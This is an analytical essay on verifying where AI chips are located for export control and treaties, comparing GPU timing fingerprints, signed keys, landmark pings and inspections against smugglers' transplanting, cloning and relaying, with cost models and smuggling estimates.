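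**A separate timed exchange** could also limit how far away the GPU can be. The GPU would answer a quick challenge with its identity key, then take three seconds to produce the fingerprint. But the verifier has to assume that the same chip answers both parts. If the owner has copied the key, a box in Tokyo can answer the quick challenge while the GPU in Shanghai supplies the fingerprint 18 milliseconds late. If the owner can't copy the key and it is in the compute die, it has already identified the chip, so the fingerprint adds little.

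Linking the two parts mathematically does not remove this assumption. If the quick replies must depend on the fingerprint, the GPU can finish measuring in Shanghai and send the result to Tokyo before the quick exchange begins. If the quick exchange comes first and determines the seed, the box can forward the seed to the GPU afterwards. In both cases the box handles the timed part alone, so this is still terrorist fraud.

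Combining the key with a fingerprint would still make cheating more awkward. If a decoy with a copied key also has to deliver fresh fingerprints, the GPU in Shanghai must stay online and in working order, and interrupt its work for every check. Investigators could also look for its regular traffic with Tokyo.

### Could software predict the answer?

All of this assumes that only the real GPU can produce its fingerprint. The history of physical unclonable functions (PUFs), circuits that turn manufacturing differences into secrets, is a reason to doubt this assumption.

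*Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (2026) distinguishes weak PUFs, which have few possible responses and are mostly used to supply keys or identifiers, from strong PUFs, which can respond to a very large number of challenges. The seeded race resembles a strong PUF. Strong PUFs are better suited to repeated checks but generally more exposed to modelling attacks, in which someone collects many challenges and responses and trains software to predict the other responses.

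The best-studied strong PUF, the arbiter PUF, also relies on a race. An electrical signal travels along two paths designed to be identical, and the response records which copy arrives first. The challenge sets the route. Because the total delay is roughly the sum of many small delays, software can learn them from examples. Designers responded with the XOR arbiter PUF, which combines several arbiters into one output. It appeared in 2007 and looked promising until an attack in 2015. *Breaking XOR Arbiter PUFs with Chosen Challenge Attack* (2023) describes the design as completely broken.

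Other designs have done little better. *PA-PUF* (2022) reports that machine learning can efficiently model nearly all PUFs that rely on signal delays. In *MLMSA* (2022), attacks on large arbiter variants took less than an hour on a personal computer, with the help of measurements taken while the circuit ran. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) notes that prediction accuracy can mislead unless researchers also report how many responses the attacker needed. A design might be safe if the attacker can see only a few hundred responses.

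A chip owner would not face that limit. He has the GPU and the measuring program, and at 2.9 seconds per run he could collect almost 30,000 responses a day. His predictions could also be imperfect, because the verifier has to accept the normal variation between runs on a genuine GPU. A model whose errors were no larger than that variation would pass.

The L40 measurements suggest that some of the underlying behaviour is simple. Alpay and Başaran's map has 36,352 entries, one for each combination of 142 SMs and 256 points in memory. A formula with about 800 numbers reproduces 98% of the map's variation. If similar delays decide most of Tee and Happel's races, a compact simulation might be possible.

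The GPU race may also be harder to model than an arbiter PUF, because it has 132 competitors instead of two, and they interfere with one another as they queue for the same counter. The decoy would also have to return each result within the time limit, but three seconds is a long time for software, and the decoy could contain a powerful processor. Tee and Happel call for experts to try repeatedly to break the method, with help from the manufacturer's knowledge of the chip.

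A successful model would amount to cloning. It might even be cheaper than copying keys, because collecting responses doesn't damage the chip. An owner with 1,000 GPUs could collect responses from all of them in parallel.

### Heat, age and restarts

A genuine GPU has to keep matching its recorded fingerprint for years. The six-hour test covered about 0.02% of a three-year working life. Tee and Happel list ageing, transport, temperature and power cycling among the conditions they still need to test.

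Laor and colleagues found that temperatures between 26.4 and 37 °C had no effect on the fingerprints, but a busy data-centre GPU can be much hotter. Rebooting one group of PCs reduced accuracy to 50.3%. Some machines kept their fingerprints, while others had a new one after every restart. A browser update reduced accuracy from about 90% to 60%, although training on several versions restored it. New GPU drivers might cause a similar drop for a tracker.

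Performance also fell outside the laboratory. Under the best conditions, the method correctly identified ten PCs with Nvidia graphics cards 95.8% of the time. In an experiment with 2,550 devices belonging to volunteers, its first guess was right between 5% and 29% of the time, depending on the test. A browser gives a program poor access to the GPU's timing, so a tracker with its own software should do better. Even so, the drop is a reason not to extrapolate from 24 GPUs.

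Load can change a fingerprint's fine detail even when its general shape is steady. Alpay and Başaran trained software to recognise individual SMs on an idle L40. Its accuracy fell from 99.2% to 8.5% under heavy load, but training on a loaded GPU raised it to 91.4%. A verifier would have to record each chip's fingerprint under several conditions, or require the same conditions at every check.

If a fingerprint drifts too far, somebody has to record it again. An owner could abuse this by claiming that the GPU had aged and offering measurements from a different one. Updating the record a little after each successful check would keep up with slow ageing without a new registration, but if a decoy ever passed, the record would start to shift towards the decoy's fingerprint.

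### A registry full of answers

A fingerprint registry needs the correct answers to all the challenges the verifier will ever send, whereas a key registry needs only one public key per chip. *Improving DRAM Performance, Security, and Reliability* (2021) describes the usual procedure for PUFs, in which a trusted server stores every possible response when it enrols a device. A seeded race has far too many responses to store, so the manufacturer would have to choose a set of seeds in advance and use each one only once.

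One check a day for three years needs 1,095 seeds. If the manufacturer made eight runs for each seed, as Tee and Happel did, registration would take about seven hours per GPU, or roughly 800 years of GPU time for a million GPUs. Hourly checks would take a week per GPU. Storage is less of an obstacle. At an assumed one megabyte per run, daily checks would need about 9 gigabytes per GPU, or 9 petabytes for a million.

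A software model of each chip would be a much smaller record, and the verifier could use it to calculate the answer to any seed. But if the verifier can build such a model, the owner probably can too.

Unlike a list of public keys, the registry would also have to stay secret, because an owner with a stolen copy could use a decoy to answer every challenge in it. Under a treaty, each government would probably want its own secret set of seeds, which would multiply the registration work.

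Tee and Happel see an advantage in using software, because it needs no change to the chip and could run on existing GPUs. But their scheme records fingerprints before sale, and millions of GPUs have already been sold. Owners who registered their own GPUs could choose which chips to measure or supply false results, so officials would have to supervise the measurement or do it themselves.

Most of these difficulties shrink if the verifier physically has the GPU. An inspector, or an official who receives a GPU after a random return request, already knows where the chip is, so a three-second run does no harm. They can run the program on a trusted computer with no network connection, which rules out both a relay and a prepared list of answers. A dozen seeds might be enough for a chip's lifetime, and registering them would take less than five minutes. The fingerprint would then help expose a substitute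 GPU carrying a copied key, which a signature and a performance test could both miss.

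## What evasion costs and how much of it must be stopped

A smuggler can afford to spend thousands of dollars per GPU to deceive a tracker. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), an April study of how many AI chips reach China illegally, notes that smuggled servers can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. On a $30,000 GPU, the markup is $15,000 to $30,000, which must cover shipping, middlemen and any decoys. A government that wants the chips for itself can spend more than the resale markup.

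Whether evasion costs less than the markup depends partly on how many chips the owner wants to hide, because some attacks get much cheaper per chip as the number grows.

### How the cost grows with the number of chips

Transplanting is mostly manual work that the owner has to repeat for each chip that holds a key. Practice and better tools would save some time, but transplanting the thousandth chip would still cost nearly as much as transplanting the hundredth. If one TPM attests for eight GPUs, the cost per GPU is an eighth of the cost of a transplant. There appears to be no published estimate of what the labour or the decoys would cost.

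Cloning is expensive at first because a team has to find a way to read the key without ruining the chip. The method would then probably work on other chips of the same model. If it uses a software flaw, each further key might cost almost nothing, but a laboratory method might still take a day per chip and destroy some of them. No one has published a cost figure for AI accelerators. The 2025 attacks on server CPUs cost under $1,000, excluding the researchers' time.

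The main expense in relaying is the link. IAPS estimated in 2024 that leasing a strand of private fibre costs $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, or $7,800 to $117,000 a month between Kaliningrad and Gdansk. It said these were rough estimates, and that many likely attackers already lease fibre and could send the extra traffic over it for almost nothing.

The number of chips hardly affects the price of the link, because signed answers are small. If each answer is one kilobyte and 10,000 chips answer once a minute, the link carries about 1.3 megabits per second, less than a video call. But every genuine key holder has to stay online, and one cut cable would make all 10,000 chips miss their checks at once. The owner also can't buy a relay that meets a strict time limit over a long distance.

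| Attack | First cost | Cost of each extra chip | Continuing cost | Published figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transplanting | Small or moderate | Labour, decoy, perhaps a spare part | Power and upkeep for each key holder | None found |
| Cloning | Large | Extraction time and ruined GPUs | Very small | None for AI accelerators |
| Relaying | Small | Almost nothing | Fibre lease, with every chip online | Fibre only: $100–$1,500 per mile per month (2024) |

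### Hiding 100 chips and hiding 10,000

A calculation with invented inputs shows how the choice of attack can change. Only the fibre rent has any published basis, since it lies near the middle of the range for Kaliningrad and Gdansk. The owner wants to hide *n* chips for three years:

```
transplanting = $20,000    + ($800 x n)
cloning       = $2,000,000 + ($100 x n)
relaying      = ($60,000 x 36 months) + ($10 x n)
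```

| Attack | 100 chips | Per chip | 10,000 chips | Per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transplanting | $100,000 | $1,000 | $8,020,000 | $802 |
| Cloning | $2,010,000 | $20,100 | $3,000,000 | $300 |
| Relaying | $2,161,000 | $21,610 | $2,260,000 | $226 |

With these inputs, transplanting is the cheapest method up to about 2,700 chips. The owner of 100 chips would therefore transplant the key holders, while the owner of 10,000 would relay the challenges, or clone the keys if a nearby landmark made relaying too slow.

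If the key is in the compute die, transplanting is no longer practical. The small smuggler's cheapest option then costs $20,100 per chip instead of $1,000, which could wipe out his markup. The larger owner wasn't going to transplant anyway, so his costs don't change.

The result depends heavily on how often extraction ruins a GPU. If one attempt in ten did, each attempt would cost another $3,000 on average, and cloning 10,000 keys would cost about $33 million. Transplanting would then again be much cheaper than cloning.

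Even $3,300 per chip is well below the markup. Once somebody has a working method, the cost of evasion alone is unlikely to stop a smuggling ring that moves thousands of GPUs. The risk of getting caught could matter more. A batch of 10,000 GPUs is worth about $300 million, so an extra 10% chance of losing it would cost the owner $30 million on average. That applies only if officials seize the GPUs before they reach China, because a later discovery can still send people to prison but doesn't recover the chips.

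### What the checks cost

The cost of running landmarks is also uncertain. IAPS estimated that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, but called its calculations "extremely tentative". At those rates, fifty landmarks would cost between $375,000 and $1.1 million over three years, which roughly agrees with its overall estimate of less than $1 million for a software-only system.

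Avellar and Grunewald (2026) give much higher figures, which they credit to the same 2024 report. They put firmware development at under $1 million and the landmarks at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At the 2024 prices, $2.5 million a year would pay for at least 380 servers. A dense network near sensitive borders might need that many, but the "several dozen" landmarks IAPS had in mind would cost far less.

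Physical inspections may be cheaper than expected. Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* proposes that importers hire private, BIS-accredited auditors. About 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, if auditors visited larger sites more often. The estimated cost is $2.5 million a year per million chips, or about $3,000 per visit. BIS could not do this with its present staff. It carries out about 1,500 checks a year on all controlled goods and has one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia.

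Inspections cost more as the number of chips grows, whereas a landmark network costs about the same for 100,000 chips as for a million. Whether pings are cheaper than inspections depends heavily on which landmark prices are right. At the 2024 server prices, 50 landmarks would cost less per year than inspections for any fleet above about 130,000 chips. At Avellar and Grunewald's prices, the break-even point might be 1 million to 5 million chips.

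### CSET's simulation

CSET made the most extensive comparison. Feldgoise told Tavenner in October 2026 that he and his colleagues had simulated more than 10 million scenarios. For each one, they calculated how much pings and inspections would cost and how many diverted chips each would be expected to detect. Pings detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario. CSET concluded that the best system would probably use pings, supported by a small number of inspections.

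That strongly supports pings within the range of costs and conditions CSET chose. Inspections could be the better option for a fleet of under a million chips if Grunewald's inspection costs are combined with the higher landmark costs, so the scenarios probably did not include that combination.

Feldgoise's description of the model covers costs and expected detections, but does not mention whether any of the simulated smugglers successfully faked an answer. This matters a great deal, because a ping system detects nothing when a decoy with a valid key answers on time. If pings would find *r* times as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections when nobody used decoys, they would lose that lead once decoys hid this share of the diverted chips:

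```
share hidden = 1 - 1/r

r = 2:    50%
r = 10:   90%
```

The formula assumes that decoys never fool an inspector, which overstates how reliable inspections are, as the alleged replicas in the Super Micro case suggest. A fair comparison would have to account for deception on both sides and for how quickly one method could spread, since a ring that learned to clone a key could use the method on all its chips of that model.

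CSET did not estimate how much smuggling the checks would deter. Feldgoise said the added costs of evasion could deter some smugglers, but called the number "unknowable". The simulation therefore measures how efficiently each method finds diverted chips, and does not count diversions that the checks deter.

### How many chips are getting through

Estimates of smuggling use either the number of chips or H100-equivalents, a measure of computing power in which a newer, faster chip counts as more than one. Epoch AI estimated that about 466,000 chips reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025, with a 90% chance that the true number was between 211,000 and 1.09 million. It put their computing power at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

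Epoch AI based these figures on two estimates. For the export side, it added up the chips in indictments and news investigations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations, failed deliveries and undetected cases. This gave a median of 530,000. For the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of sellers by the amount each probably sold, which gave a median of 700,000.

The largest unknown is the share of smuggling that anyone detects. Epoch AI considered rates from 10% to 80% plausible, with a median of 25%, drawing partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Before the other adjustments, 282,000 H100-equivalents of detected smuggling would imply a total of about 350,000 at an 80% detection rate and 2.8 million at 10%.

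Two other estimates are similar but provide little independent confirmation. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025), a release from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gave a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the CNAS work to the end of 2025 and got 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI based its model of the Chinese market on the same CNAS work, so an error there could affect all three estimates.

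Documented shipments are far smaller. Kondi's September 2026 study for the research group C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million over about six months. It also found 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million in total. Kondi counted only chips that the records named explicitly and called the findings almost certainly an underestimate.

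Two cases, Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, make up about 89% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversion cases. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The allegation that the other 50,000 or so went to China remains unproven. McGuire (2026) notes in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that Huang did not tell senators how many chips reached Megaspeed.

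A chip registry should reveal a gap of that size. If those 50,000 GPUs had been required to answer landmarks, someone would have had to fake 50,000 sets of answers or explain why the chips hadn't responded. Evasion may be less concentrated than it appears, because large schemes attract more attention from prosecutors and reporters. But the concentration suggests that tracking could be useful even if it caught only a few large operations.

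BIS also has a new opportunity to impose checks. According to McGuire, a rule issued in November 2026 requires licences for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and Grunewald suggests making audits a condition of such licences. The same rule bars China from renting large quantities of the chips it may not buy. Location checks can't enforce this ban, because a GPU that really is in Malaysia would pass even if a customer in China were using it over the internet.

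### The case for an imperfect check

IAPS divides owners into three groups. Minimally adversarial owners, such as large US technology companies, would spend little on cheating and badly want to avoid discovery. Covertly adversarial owners, such as shell companies, would spend substantially but still want to stay hidden. Openly adversarial owners, such as some governments and their intelligence agencies, would spend heavily and not care about being caught.

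The report argues that even an insecure check would deter minimally adversarial owners and probably covertly adversarial ones, because they would struggle to keep their false locations consistent. The check would also force openly adversarial owners to build, run and repair their deceptions, and occasionally expose one. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* also favours an imperfect check, as an early warning for BIS.

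This argument is convincing for careless smugglers but weaker for shell companies, because it mainly concerns owners who manipulate response times. A decoy with a cloned or transplanted key gives consistent answers without any effort.

IAPS compares an imperfect check to an email spam filter, which is worth having even though some spam gets through. But people know roughly how well their spam filter works because they see the spam it misses, whereas a verifier never sees the decoys that pass. A year without failed checks could mean that nobody cheated or that nobody who cheated was caught.

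### When a pass is misleading

Critics can object that a check with known weaknesses might be worse than none if officials trust it too much. *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) argues that the Chip Security Act is not a viable solution and could do more harm than good.

How much a pass should reassure anyone depends on who is being checked. Suppose, for illustration, that officials think 10% of a certain kind of site have secretly moved their GPUs, and that honest sites pass 99% of the time:

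| Share of cheating sites that pass | Chance that a site which passes is cheating |
|---|---|
| 5% (careless smugglers) | 0.6% |
| 90% (owners with good decoys) | 9% |

The official sees the same result on screen in both cases. An official who assumes cheats are careless will think the risk has almost disappeared, when it may have barely changed. This is why Tee and Happel's warning about key extraction matters, even if most smugglers never try to extract a key.

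False assurance does the most damage when it changes a decision. If officials use tracking only to choose where to send inspectors, a missed decoy leaves them no worse off than before. But if a government relaxed its export restrictions, as IAPS hopes, because it trusted checks that a decoy could pass, smugglers might get more chips than they would have without tracking.

A verifier could reduce this danger by measuring how often decoys get through. It could pay specialists to build decoys, register them as ordinary GPUs without telling the staff who run the checks, and count how many the staff detect. The system would then have a known error rate, at least against cheats with similar skills and budgets.

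### How much a state would need to hide

Smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. If tracking had stopped half of the smuggling, China would have had about a sixth less computing power. That would have been a major success for export enforcement, although hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents would still have got through.

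The same error could ruin an agreement to limit AI development. The smuggled chips were only about 3% of the world's AI computing power, but that was comparable to everything xAI, a leading US AI company, had at the time. A government that hid that share from its treaty partners might have enough to run a secret project on the scale of a leading company.

A government can also spread the cost of evasion over many more GPUs. The hypothetical $2 million for developing a cloning method would use up most of the profit on 100 smuggled GPUs, but it would add only $20 per GPU for a state trying to hide 100,000 of them. Even if development cost $200 million, the state would spend only $2,000 per GPU.

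Avellar and Grunewald see export controls as a way to test checks that could later support international agreements. Years of catching resellers would show whether landmarks, registries and inspections work at scale. That experience would reveal much less about whether a government laboratory can copy an accelerator's key, because most resellers would have no reason to try.
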